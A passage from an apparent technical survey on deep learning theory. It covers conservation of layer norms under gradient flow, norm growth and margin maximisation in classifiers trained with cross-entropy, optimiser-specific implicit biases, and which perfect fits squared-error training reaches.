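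Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the same law from the symmetry of the loss under rescaling of a hidden unit. Gradient flow conserves a quantity for each such symmetry. Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, argue that the chain rule in the proof of Du and colleagues may fail for a non-negligible part of the training time, because the ReLU has no derivative at zero. Their own proof fixes this, but it assumes that no weight changes sign during the period it covers.

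### What the law controls

With the law, a single function of time describes all $L$ norms:

$$\|W_l(t)\|_F^2=\|W_l(0)\|_F^2+S(t)\quad\text{for every } l.$$

How $S$ changes depends on the loss. Under squared error, examples whose output lies between zero and the target increase $S$, and examples that overshoot the target decrease it. Under cross-entropy, $S$ keeps rising once the network classifies every training example correctly. The next section derives the rate.

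Nothing in the law caps $S$. Fitting the data doesn't cap it either, because two hidden units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel exactly, however large and well balanced those weights are. Another conserved quantity can't be expected to limit $S$ either. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, prove that for two-layer ReLU networks without biases, every quantity gradient flow conserves on all datasets is a function of the unit-by-unit differences. Their computations on selected deeper networks found no other conserved quantities.

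Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 examples with squared error, using gradient descent with a small step size. In one run, the squared norms of all three layers' weights started near 0.1. After 10,000 steps they were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68, about 430 times larger but still within 0.9 of one another. In a second run, the squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. Because each layer gained about 45, the ratio of the largest to the next largest fell from 10 to 1.2.

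The law limits how far the norms can fall. No squared norm can be negative, so $S$ can't drop below minus the smallest initial squared norm. Consider the untrained network of width 1024 from the previous section, with a single output unit whose incoming weights have the same variance as the others. The output layer starts with a squared norm of about 2 and each hidden layer with 2048. Gradient flow can therefore take at most 2 off a hidden layer's 2048, which lowers its Frobenius norm of 45 by less than 0.1%. At five layers, the bound of Golowich and colleagues allows a Frobenius norm only about 25% above the spectral norm. A hidden layer that starts with a spectral norm of 2.8 could meet that condition only if its spectral norm grew to at least 36.

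A stronger law holds for layers with no ReLU between them, and it could produce the low rank that such bounds need. Du and colleagues prove that gradient flow then conserves the whole matrix $W_lW_l^{\top}-W_{l+1}^{\top}W_{l+1}$. If this matrix starts at zero, the two layers have the same singular values throughout training. In a run of such layers that ends in a single output, every layer then has rank one, because the last one does. Le and Jegelka extend this law to groups of ReLU units that are active on the same training examples, but they show that it fails for ReLU layers in general.

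### A chain with unequal weights

Suppose a chain with two weights, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, is trained with squared error on the single example $x=1$, $y=3.5$. Gradient flow conserves $w_1^2-w_2^2$ and stops when $w_1w_2=3.5$, and these two conditions determine the final weights. The three starting points below all give the same initial function, $f(x)=0.25x$.

| Starting weights $(w_1,w_2)$ | Conserved $w_1^2-w_2^2$ | Final weights | Final sum of squares |
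|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1.87, 1.87) | 7.00 |
| (1, 0.25) | 0.94 | (2, 1.75) | 7.06 |
| (10, 0.025) | 100.00 | (10.006, 0.350) | 100.24 |

The balanced start ends with the smallest possible sum of squares for two weights whose product is 3.5. In the second row, the ratio of the weights falls from 4 to 1.14 because the smaller weight has the larger gradient. In the third row, the large weight hardly moves, and nearly all the change in the product comes from the small one. Gradient flow kept the weights small only where they were already small and balanced. All three runs start from the same function and end at the same function, but the third ends with a sum of squares fourteen times that of the first.

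If the target is changed to 0, training from the second start ends at the lower limit, $(0.97, 0)$, where the smaller weight is zero and the larger one has lost only 3% of its size.

### A lower limit on each layer's gradient

The identity also limits how weak a layer's gradient can be. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two matrices is never larger than the product of their Frobenius norms, so $|f(x)|\le\|W_l\|_F\,\|\partial f/\partial W_l\|_F$ and

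$$\Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_l}\Big\|_F\ge\frac{|f(x)|}{\|W_l\|_F}.$$

A layer's gradient can't vanish, at any depth, as long as the output and the layer's own norm stay moderate. In the two-layer example, the inequality guarantees a gradient norm of at least $12/7.07=1.70$ for the first layer and 8.49 for the last, and the actual gradient norms are 2 and 9.49. In the chain, the inequality holds with equality.

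The lower bound on the gradient norm is weak in wide layers because their Frobenius norm is large. With an output of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 45, the bound is only 0.022. For a single input, the gradient is the outer product of two vectors, so the spectral norm can replace the Frobenius norm in the denominator. With a spectral norm of 2.8, the bound rises to 0.35.

A deep network can have tiny gradients at every layer if its output is also tiny. In the fifty-layer chain with every weight equal to 0.8, the gradients are about 0.00002 at every layer, and the inequality still holds because the output on $x=1$ is about 0.00001. The inequality rules out a network with a sizeable output in which a layer with an ordinary weight norm receives almost no gradient.

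Training uses the gradient of the loss, which averages over examples. The same argument gives

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}}{\partial W_l}\Big\|_F\ge\frac{1}{\|W_l\|_F}\,\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i'\,f(x_i)\Big|.$$

The sum is the same for every layer, but it shrinks as the network fits the data, and its positive and negative terms can cancel. So the guarantee for the loss can disappear even when every output is large.

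### Finite steps

The finite steps used in real training break the conservation law. When a step changes $W_l$ by $-\eta G_l$, where $G_l$ is the layer's loss gradient, the squared norm of $W_l$ changes by $-2\eta\langle W_l,G_l\rangle+\eta^2\|G_l\|_F^2$. The first term is the same for all layers, so each step changes the difference between two layers' squared norms by exactly $\eta^2$ times the difference between their squared gradient norms, as Medeiros (2026) concludes in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*.

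In the two-weight chain, this drift always reduces the imbalance $w_1^2-w_2^2$ while the step is moderate. Hofmann (2026) shows in *The Map Behind the Flow* that a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the imbalance by $1-\eta^2r^2$, where $r$ is the current error. At the starting point $(1,0.25)$ the error is $-3.25$, so a first step of size 0.1 cuts the imbalance by 11%, and a step of size 0.01 cuts it by 0.1%. Drift doesn't reduce the imbalance in every model, however. When Hofmann replaces the first weight with a vector, a second term appears that pushes the imbalance the other way whenever the error and the vector point in different directions.

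Larger steps change the outcome more. Gradient descent often drives the largest curvature of the loss up to about $2/\eta$, called the edge of stability, where the weights oscillate instead of settling. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, find that in the two-weight chain these oscillations shrink the imbalance but may die out before removing it. At any solution where gradient descent can settle, the difference of squares is at most $2\sqrt{1/\eta^2-y^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $y=3.5$ this limit is 18.7, so gradient descent can't settle at the endpoint in the third row of the table, where the difference is 100.

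In real networks, the measured drift is slow when the steps are small. In Medeiros's experiments, the total drift grew roughly as the learning rate to a power between 1.1 and 1.6, depending on the architecture, the loss and the width. The power is lower than the 2 in the formula because smaller steps mean that more of them are needed to fit the data. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, bound the expected drift under SGD by a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes, provided that the gradients stay bounded on average. They tracked an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 steps and found that the drift scaled with the square of the learning rate, but 50 steps are only a small part of a normal training run.

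Fewer proofs cover gradient descent itself. Du and colleagues prove approximate balance only for matrix factorisation, which seeks $U$ and $V$ such that $UV^{\top}$ equals a given matrix $M$ of rank $r$. With small random starting weights and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, $U^{\top}U-V^{\top}V$ stays small, the squared norms of $U$ and $V$ never exceed $5\sqrt r\,\|M\|_F$, and descent converges to a near-perfect solution. For rank one, they allow a constant step size and show that the components of the two factors along $M$'s singular vectors stay within a constant ratio of each other. Balance does limit the size of the weights here, because the target fixes the product and there is no ReLU between the factors. They leave the general case of finite steps open.

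The law also depends on the training rule. According to the 2025 paper by Marcotte and colleagues, weight decay makes the differences shrink exponentially towards zero. For a simplified version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately, they found numerically that two-layer linear networks have no conserved quantities when they have more than one weight per layer.

### Biases, convolutions and skip connections

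Biases change the conservation law only slightly. As Le and Jegelka point out, a bias acts like a weight from an extra input that always equals 1, so it counts as an incoming weight. For each hidden unit, gradient flow then conserves the sum of the squared incoming weights and squared bias, minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. For two layers further apart, it conserves the lower layer's squared weight norm, plus the squared biases of every layer from the lower one to the one just below the upper one, minus the upper layer's squared weight norm.

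The lower limit on the gradient suffers more. With bias vectors $b_m$, the identity becomes

$$f(x)=\Big\langle W_l,\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_l}\Big\rangle+\sum_{m=l}^{L}b_m\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m}.$$

Biases can therefore produce the output on their own. If every hidden unit is inactive and the output bias is 3, the network outputs 3 while the gradient for every weight is zero.

Du and colleagues show that the layer law still holds for convolutional layers, where many connections share the same small filter of weights, if each shared weight is counted once. Marcotte and colleagues (2025) give a version for single channels, where a channel is the set of outputs that one filter bank produces across the image. In a block of two convolutional layers, gradient flow conserves only one quantity per hidden channel, the difference between the squared norm of the filters leading out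 of it and that of the filters leading in.

Residual networks add a block's input to its output through a skip connection, so a block computes $x+U\max(0,Vx)$. The added $x$ doesn't depend on the block's weights, so the gradients with respect to $U$ and $V$ keep the same form, and the differences between their squared norms stay constant as before. The law fails between blocks, because scaling up $U$ in one block and scaling down $V$ in the next no longer cancel when the skipped signal isn't scaled. Marcotte and colleagues prove, for filters that span the whole image, that gradient flow conserves no function of these two matrices alone. Le and Jegelka recover a law between blocks that includes the skip connection's weights when those are trainable. Most residual networks use plain skips in most blocks, so one block's norms can grow while another's don't change. The lower limit on the gradient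 fails there too, since the output can travel through the skips and leave a block's weights with almost no influence on it.

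## Norm growth in classifiers trained past a perfect fit

Gradient flow changes every layer's squared norm by the same amount, $S(t)$. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay, $S(t)$ grows without limit once the network classifies every training example correctly.

### Why no finite weights minimise the loss

Each example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and its margin $q_i = y_i f(x_i)$ is positive when the network classifies it correctly. The exponential loss $e^{-q}$ gives the simplest formulas. Two-class cross-entropy (the logistic loss) is almost identical at large margins, and the two differ by 0.3% at $q=5$. The formulas below sum the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, which only changes the unit of time.

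Once every margin is positive, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so it approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity. Gradient flow can't stop on the way either. For the exponential loss, the rate at which every squared layer norm changes becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 2\sum_{i} q_i\, e^{-q_i},$$

and every term on the right is positive. The argument fails if some examples stay misclassified, because larger weights raise the loss on the errors.

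### Logistic regression

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go in the linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, on data that some linear function classifies perfectly. They prove that

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + r(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This vector is the solution of the classical support vector machine, and no other direction has a larger smallest margin for its length. The remainder $r(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ for the rest. The result holds from any starting point, and for ordinary gradient descent with any fixed step size below a threshold that depends on the data.

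The norm grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. With one weight and one example $x=1$, gradient flow on the exponential loss follows $dw/dt = e^{-w}$. If $w$ starts at zero, then $w=\log(1+t)$ and the loss is $1/(1+t)$. Each unit increase in $w$ divides the gradient by $e$, so the next unit takes $e$ times as long.

The examples with the smallest margins determine the direction in which the weights grow. An example whose margin is larger by 5 contributes less than 1% as much to the gradient, since $e^{-5}\approx 0.007$. Late in training, every update is therefore nearly a combination of the smallest-margin examples, and these updates eventually add up to far more than the starting weights.

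The direction of the weights takes a very long time to converge. For example, if the training examples are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both labelled $+1$, and the weights start from zero, the two weights evolve separately, with $w_1=\frac12\log(1+4t)$ and $w_2=\log(1+t)$. Since $\hat w=(0.5,1)$, the ratio $w_1/w_2$ should approach 0.5.

| Time $t$ | Weights | $w_1/w_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | (4.15, 6.91) | 0.600 | $1.25\times10^{-3}$ |
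| $10^6$ | (7.60, 13.82) | 0.550 | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | (14.51, 27.63) | 0.525 | $1.25\times10^{-12}$ |

Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss typically falls like $1/t$, but the direction of the weights and the margin approach their limits only like $1/\log t$. Halving the remaining error in the direction therefore requires squaring the training time. They use this to explain why more training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors, even while its loss on held-out data rises. If the classifier gets a held-out example wrong, its loss on that example grows in proportion to the weight norm, although the prediction doesn't change.

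### The normalised margin in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to deep networks. Write $\theta$ for all the weights as one vector and $\rho=\|\theta\|$ for its length. To cancel the effect of scaling, they compare networks by the normalised margin

$$\bar\gamma = \frac{\min_i q_i}{\rho^L}.$$

They make four assumptions:

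- The network's output is regular enough for the chain rule to hold along the training path. ReLU networks satisfy this.
- The network is homogeneous, which rules out biases above the first layer.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses do.
- At some time $t_0$ the summed loss falls below 1 for the exponential loss, or below $\log 2$ for the logistic loss and cross-entropy. One misclassified example would cost at least that much on its own, so from then on every example is classified correctly.

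The normalised margin itself can dip for a while, so the theorem concerns a smoothed version,

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/\mathrm{Loss})}{\rho^L},$$

which is never larger than $\bar\gamma$ and never smaller than $\bar\gamma-\log N/\rho^L$. Lyu and Li prove that under gradient flow $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases after $t_0$, that the loss goes to zero, and that the norm goes to infinity, so the gap between the two versions vanishes.

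The proof splits the movement of the weights into a radial part, which changes their length, and a tangential part, which changes their direction $\hat\theta=\theta/\rho$. By homogeneity, the squared length grows at the rate $2L\sum_i q_i e^{-q_i}$, which is at least $2L\,\mathrm{Loss}\,\log(1/\mathrm{Loss})$. It follows that if all the movement is radial, $\log(1/\mathrm{Loss})$ grows by at least as large a factor as $\rho^L$, and $\tilde\gamma$ can't fall. Any tangential movement lowers the loss further without lengthening the weights, which pushes $\tilde\gamma$ up:

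$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \;\ge\; L\,\Big(\frac{d}{dt}\log\rho\Big)^{-1}\Big\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big\|^2 .$$

The smoothed margin therefore rises whenever the direction changes. It also has an upper limit, so the direction must turn less and less for each unit of growth in $\log\rho$. Lyu and Li use this to show that any direction the weights settle towards is a stationary point of the problem

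$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to } q_i(\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for every example.}$$

Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. A stationary point is one that meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, under which the weight vector is a non-negative combination of the gradients of the smallest margins. For a linear model, every KKT point is optimal, so the theorem gives the support vector machine solution.

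### How fast each layer grows

Lyu and Li also prove matching upper and lower bounds on the rates, up to constant factors:

$$\rho \sim (\log t)^{1/L},\qquad \mathrm{Loss}\sim\frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}}.$$

A short calculation shows where the powers come from. Once the direction has settled and one example dominates the loss, the margin $q=\bar\gamma\rho^L$ obeys

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=L^2\,\bar\gamma^{2/L}\,q^{\,2-2/L}\,e^{-q}.$$

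With $L=1$ the power of $q$ disappears and the margin grows like $\log t$, as in logistic regression. In a deeper network, larger weights in the other layers increase each layer's gradient, so the loss falls somewhat faster. The exponential still dominates, and $q$ is about $\log t+(2-2/L)\log\log t$. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Quantity | $t=1{,}000$ | $t=1{,}000{,}000$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
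| Weight norm, $L=1$ | 6.9 | 13.8 | doubles |
| Weight norm, $L=5$ | 1.47 | 1.69 | up 15% |
| Weight norm to the power 5, $L=5$ | 6.9 | 13.8 | doubles |
| Loss, $L=1$ | $1.0\times10^{-3}$ | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | 1,000 times smaller |
| Loss, $L=5$ | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | 3,000 times smaller |

Depth slows the growth of each layer's norm but not of the product of the norms. By the conservation law, all the squared layer norms rise by the same amount, so each norm ends up close to $\rho/\sqrt L$. Their product therefore grows like $\rho^L$, which grows like $\log t$.

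The constants matter at realistic times. Take a chain of five weights that all start at 1, trained on the single example $x=1$ with label $+1$. Solving the equation for $q$ numerically gives weights of 1.65 at $t=1{,}000$ and 1.82 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The product of the weights grows from 12.4 to 20.1, a factor of 1.6 instead of the 2 that growth proportional to $\log t$ would give, because the $\log\log t$ term is still a sizeable part of the product. The same term explains the remark in *Theory III* (Banburski, Liao and colleagues, 2019) that the product diverges faster than logarithmically in deep networks. The excess is only a multiple of $\log\log t$, so it doesn't conflict with Lyu and Li's rates.

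These rates apply late in training, when the growth is much larger than the initial weights. Each hidden layer of the width-1024 network starts with a squared norm of 2048, so $S(t)$ must be well above 2048 before the layers' norms become nearly equal.

### Ten thousand epochs on MNIST

Lyu and Li tested the theorem on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They used SGD to train two versions of a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. One version had biases, and the other had none above the first layer. They divided the margin by the product of the four layers' norms instead of by $\rho^L$, and they prove the same kind of monotone growth for this normalized margin.

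At a constant step size of 0.01, both versions fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). The normalised margin kept rising, but reached only about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 epochs. In a second run, the step size was increased as the loss fell, to make up for the shrinking gradient. The margin reached about $1.2\times10^{-3}$, nearly seven times as much, and the loss fell below $10^{-800}$, which is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

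A loss that small means the smallest margin was at least about 1,800. Dividing this by the normalised margin gives at least 1.5 million for the product of the layers' norms, compared with about 18,000 for a typical draw of the initial weights. The product grew this much in the same run that improved the normalised margin most.

For fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin on an example is a lower bound on how far the input must move before the prediction changes. Lyu and Li found that longer training, which enlarged this margin, made their networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the input, on both training and test images.

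### Is this a hidden control of complexity?

Poggio, Banburski and Liao (2019), in *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, argue that minimising cross-entropy by gradient descent involves a "hidden norm control" that lets overparameterised networks generalise. They write each layer as $W_l=\rho_l V_l$, where $\rho_l$ is the layer's Frobenius norm and $V_l$ has norm 1. Under gradient flow the direction then moves as

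$$\frac{dV_l}{dt}=\frac{1}{\rho_l}\,P_l\,\frac{dW_l}{dt},$$

where $P_l$ removes the component along $V_l$. Next they consider training with an explicit constraint that every $V_l$ has norm 1, which gives the same equation with $\rho_l$ in place of $1/\rho_l$. The two equations differ only by a positive factor, so the directions come to rest at the same points. This works only for the Euclidean norm. Poggio and colleagues conclude that ordinary gradient descent implicitly respects a unit-norm constraint on each layer's direction.

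The mathematics is sound, but the unit-norm constraint does not itself control anything. Every non-zero matrix has norm 1 after division by its own norm, whatever the training algorithm or the function. Rescaling also leaves every prediction unchanged, so a network that has memorised random labels satisfies the constraint as well as one that has learned the true labels. Lyu and Li's theorem likewise applies to random labels, if a homogeneous network fits them. Gradient descent controls the direction of the weights, which matters for generalisation only through the size of the normalised margin it reaches.

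The generalisation bound of Golowich and colleagues depends on the weights through the product of the layers' norms divided by the margin, which is the reciprocal of the normalised margin. The theorem on the normalised margin therefore guarantees that this ratio doesn't grow without limit as the norms diverge, but the ratio can still settle at a very large value. For a four-layer fully connected network and 60,000 examples, the weight term guarantees a gap of at most ten percentage points only if the ratio, multiplied by the input length, is at most about 3.7. In the better of the two MNIST runs, the ratio alone was about 830, and it would be larger if the norms of the convolutional layers counted every copy of each shared weight.

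As experimental evidence, Poggio and colleagues also trained three-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting points, divided every layer by its Frobenius norm, and found that the test loss of the rescaled networks closely tracked their training loss. But similar losses don't imply similar error rates. If normalisation shrinks all ten class scores to within 0.01 of zero, the cross-entropy on any example is within 0.02 of $\log 10\approx 2.30$, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Their plot includes a network trained on random labels that has no training errors but a test error at chance level.

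Banburski and colleagues concede much of this in the longer version of the argument. They say the mechanism explains generalisation when the architecture is fixed and the number of examples goes to infinity, but not in the usual case of more weights than examples. In the limit of infinite data no hidden control is needed, because the classical bound based on the number of weights also goes to zero. They leave bounds on the classification error at a finite sample size as an open problem.

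### Stationary points and slow convergence

Even as a statement about margins, the result is weaker than "gradient descent maximises the margin", because a stationary point can be a poor one. Take two inputs of length 1, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(-0.28,0.96)$, both labelled $+1$, and a network with two hidden units,

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1\cdot x)+v_2\max(0,w_2\cdot x).$$

One solution uses a single unit pointing along $(0.6,0.8)$, which has inner product 0.6 with both inputs. It needs a sum of squared weights of 3.33 to reach a margin of 1. Another solution gives each example its own unit, with $w_1=x_1$, $w_2=x_2$ and $v_1=v_2=1$, and its sum of squared weights is 4. Each unit is inactive on the other unit's example because $x_1\cdot x_2$ is negative. If training starts from this second solution, each unit receives gradient only from its own example. Gradient flow then increases the norms of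 both units indefinitely without changing their directions, and the normalised margin stays at 0.25, although the single-unit solution achieves 0.30.

Lyu and Li acknowledge that such examples are easy to construct, but say that convergence to a stationary point is perhaps the best one can prove for a first-order method without more assumptions about the network. Stronger results exist for special cases. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, cite a 2021 proof that gradient flow turns a two-layer leaky ReLU network into a linear classifier when the data are symmetric. (A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of returning zero.) Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, add that this classifier has the largest margin among linear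 classifiers.

Lyu and Li also left open whether the direction of the weights converges. They constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Cai and colleagues credit Ji and Telgarsky (2020) with ruling this out under gradient flow for a class of functions that includes ReLU networks.

The other main objection is that logarithmic convergence is too slow to matter in a real training run, but some methods are faster. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for linear models with the exponential loss, aggressive step sizes that compensate for the vanishing gradient improve the rate from $1/\log t$ to $\log t/\sqrt t$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.014 instead of 0.072 after a million steps. Poggio and colleagues calculate that weight normalisation, which trains each layer's length and direction separately,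 is faster still on a linear model with one closest example, where its error falls like $t^{-\frac12\log t}$. Both results are for modified algorithms, and plain gradient descent at a constant step size remains slow. Faster convergence also means faster norm growth. If the loss falls exponentially with the number of steps, as it did in Lyu and Li's second run, the margin grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of its logarithm.

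### ReLU networks with finite steps

Lyu and Li also prove their results for gradient descent with finite steps, with $t$ replaced by the sum of the step sizes, but only for networks whose output is a smooth function of the weights. This excludes ReLU networks, because the proof needs a guarantee that each step lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the squared gradient, and they know of no such guarantee for non-smooth functions.

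Kou and colleagues close part of this gap for two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains only the first layer. $L$ is effectively 1 here, and they find that the norm grows like $\log t$ and the loss falls like $1/t$, as in the linear case. All training examples also end up with the same normalised margin.

The results on rank matter more for the bounds. The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm, so a rank-one matrix has stable rank 1. Gradient descent provably drives the stable rank of the weights to 1 in leaky ReLU networks and keeps it below a constant in ReLU networks. In a ReLU example with exactly orthogonal inputs, the stable rank converges to about 2. The Frobenius norm is then about 1.4 times the spectral norm, compared with 16 times in the untrained network of width 1024.

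However, the theorem requires very unusual data, in which the inner product between any two inputs is smaller than their squared length divided by a large multiple of the number of examples. With 1,000 examples of length 1, every inner product must be well below 0.001. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have typical inner products of about $1/\sqrt d$, so random inputs would need far more than a million dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem also requires small initial weights and a small step size.

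### Biases, skip connections and smooth activations

Cai and colleagues extend the theory to networks that are only approximately homogeneous. In an exactly homogeneous network of order $M$, the inner product of the weights with the gradient of the output equals $M$ times the output. They allow an error in this identity that grows no faster than $\rho^{M-1}$, where $\rho$ is the weight norm. The extended theory covers networks with biases, skip connections and smooth activations such as GELU, a rounded version of the ReLU. It also covers the standard residual networks of 18 to 152 layers if batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values over a batch of examples) is removed. It excludes networks with normalisation layers or the softmax attention used in most language models.

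The rates are the same as before, with $M$ in place of $L$, but training must first bring the loss below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network is from homogeneous. For the 152-layer residual network, $M=152$, so the formula predicts that the weight norm grows by less than 0.5% between $t=1{,}000$ and $t=1{,}000{,}000$, while its 152nd power doubles.

The result holds because the highest-order part of the network dominates as the weights grow. If we multiply all the weights in the network $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x+b_1)+b_2$ by 10, the product term grows a hundredfold and the final bias $b_2$ only tenfold, so $b_2$ drops out of the limiting margin problem. The skipped signal $x$ in a residual block $x+U\max(0,Vx)$ drops out for the same reason, so the limit describes a residual network without its skip connections. Real training stops long before the skips become negligible,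 so the limit is a doubtful guide to trained residual networks. Cai and colleagues prove convergence in direction for ReLU networks under gradient flow, but their KKT theorem and results for finite step sizes require a differentiable network.

### Adam and Muon maximise other margins

Lyu and Li's margin uses the Euclidean norm because the optimiser is gradient descent, and other optimisers correspond to other norms. For example, consider a linear model trained from zero on a single example $x=(2,1)$ with label $+1$. Gradient descent adds multiples of $x$ to the weights, so they move along $(2,1)$, the direction with the largest margin for a given Euclidean norm. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry changes both weights equally, so they move along $(1,1)$, the direction with the largest margin for a given maximum absolute weight.

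*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Adam behaves like the sign-based method in the limit. The weights approach a KKT point of the margin problem in which the largest absolute weight replaces the Euclidean norm. For Muon, which sets all the singular values of each layer's averaged gradient to 1, the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer.

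Gronich and Vardi's theorems assume a smooth network, weights that converge in direction with a positive margin, and a step size that decays faster than $t^{1/L-1}$. The theorems also leave out the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its updates. An earlier analysis that kept the constant found a bias towards the Euclidean margin, because the gradients eventually shrink below the constant and Adam then acts like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi argue that the constant is negligible throughout a typical run.

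They checked the predictions on two-layer networks that learned to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and a sign-based method reached the largest margins under the max norm (the size of the largest weight), and Muon reached the largest margin under the spectral norm. The pattern held for ordinary ReLUs as well as for the squared ReLUs that the theory covers. They can extend the theorems to ReLU networks only under an extra condition on how the gradients converge, and that condition appeared to fail in their ReLU runs.

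The difference between optimisers is large for generalisation bounds. A $1024\times1024$ matrix whose entries all have size $a$ has a Frobenius norm of $1024a$, so Adam's bias towards a small largest weight only weakly limits the Frobenius norms in the bound of Golowich and colleagues. Muon is biased towards a small spectral norm, and the spectral bounds contain the product of these norms across layers. However, those bounds also contain each layer's distance from its reference matrix, which can be large in a wide layer even when the spectral norm is small.

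## Whether training on squared error finds small weights

Under squared error a network can reach zero loss at finite weights, so the norms need not diverge as they do under cross-entropy. But a network with more weights than examples usually has infinitely many perfect fits, with norms ranging from small to very large, and the generalisation bounds are useful only for fits with small norms.

For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest, because the weights $w$ never leave the space that the training inputs span. Any other perfect fit $w'$ gives the same output on every training input, so $w'-w$ is perpendicular to that space. By Pythagoras,

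$$\|w'\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|w'-w\|^2 .$$

With the single example $x=(3,4)$, $y=10$, gradient descent from zero ends at $(1.2, 1.6)$, which has norm 2. The weights $(0,2.5)$ also fit, but their norm is 2.5.

### A single ReLU unit

The proof requires that the updates stay in the span of the inputs and that a perfect fit satisfy one linear equation per example. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) shows that both conditions hold for a single unit with a strictly increasing activation such as the leaky ReLU, because only one weighted sum produces a given output. If gradient flow brings such a unit to zero loss, its weights end at the perfect fit nearest their starting point.

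An ordinary ReLU unit breaks the second condition because it outputs 0 for every weighted sum that isn't positive, so a target of 0 requires only $w\cdot x\le 0$. The unit also stops learning from an example once it outputs 0 on that example. Vardi and Shamir built a three-example dataset in which this matters. The inputs are $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$, the targets are 16, 18 and 0, and $\gamma$ is a number they vary. The weights $(5,-1,s)$ fit all three examples for any $s\le 0$, and the smallest fit has $s=0$.

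| $\gamma$ | Final third weight $s$ | Norm above the smallest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between $-0.045$ and $-0.035$ | under 0.004% |
| 2 | between $-0.12$ and $-0.10$ | under 0.03% |
| 5 | between $-0.22$ and $-0.20$ | under 0.1% |

Gradient flow from zero first moves the weights in the direction $(120,20,0)$. The second weight becomes positive, so the third example switches the unit on and produces an output above its target of 0. The flow then reduces this error by decreasing the second and third weights. The second weight falls towards $-1$ and the third example switches the unit off. The other two inputs have a zero in the third position, so the third weight never returns to 0.

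Vardi and Shamir use this example to show that minimizing a function of the weights can't explain which perfect fit gradient flow from zero reaches. Suppose it always ended at a perfect fit with the lowest value of some function $R$. All four endpoints in the table lie on the same line of perfect fits, so $R$ must take its lowest value on that line at all four. Rotating or rescaling the data does the same to the endpoints, so $R$ can't change when we move any weight vector a certain small fraction of its length in a perpendicular direction. Steps like this in different directions connect all vectors of one length, and a chain of them leads to vectors as long as we like. $R$ therefore has the same value at every non-zero weight vector, so it can't determine which fit gradient flow reaches.

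They also prove that if gradient flow from zero reaches zero loss, the final norm is at most twice the smallest possible. Let $w^*$ be any perfect fit and $\phi$ the ReLU. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac12\|w-w^*\|^2=-\sum_i\phi'(w\cdot x_i)\,\big(\phi(w\cdot x_i)-\phi(w^*\cdot x_i)\big)\,\big(w\cdot x_i-w^*\cdot x_i\big).$$

The ReLU is nondecreasing, so the two brackets never have opposite signs, and the distance to $w^*$ can't grow. The flow starts at distance $\|w^*\|$ from $w^*$, so it ends within that distance. The triangle inequality then gives $\|w\|\le2\|w^*\|$.

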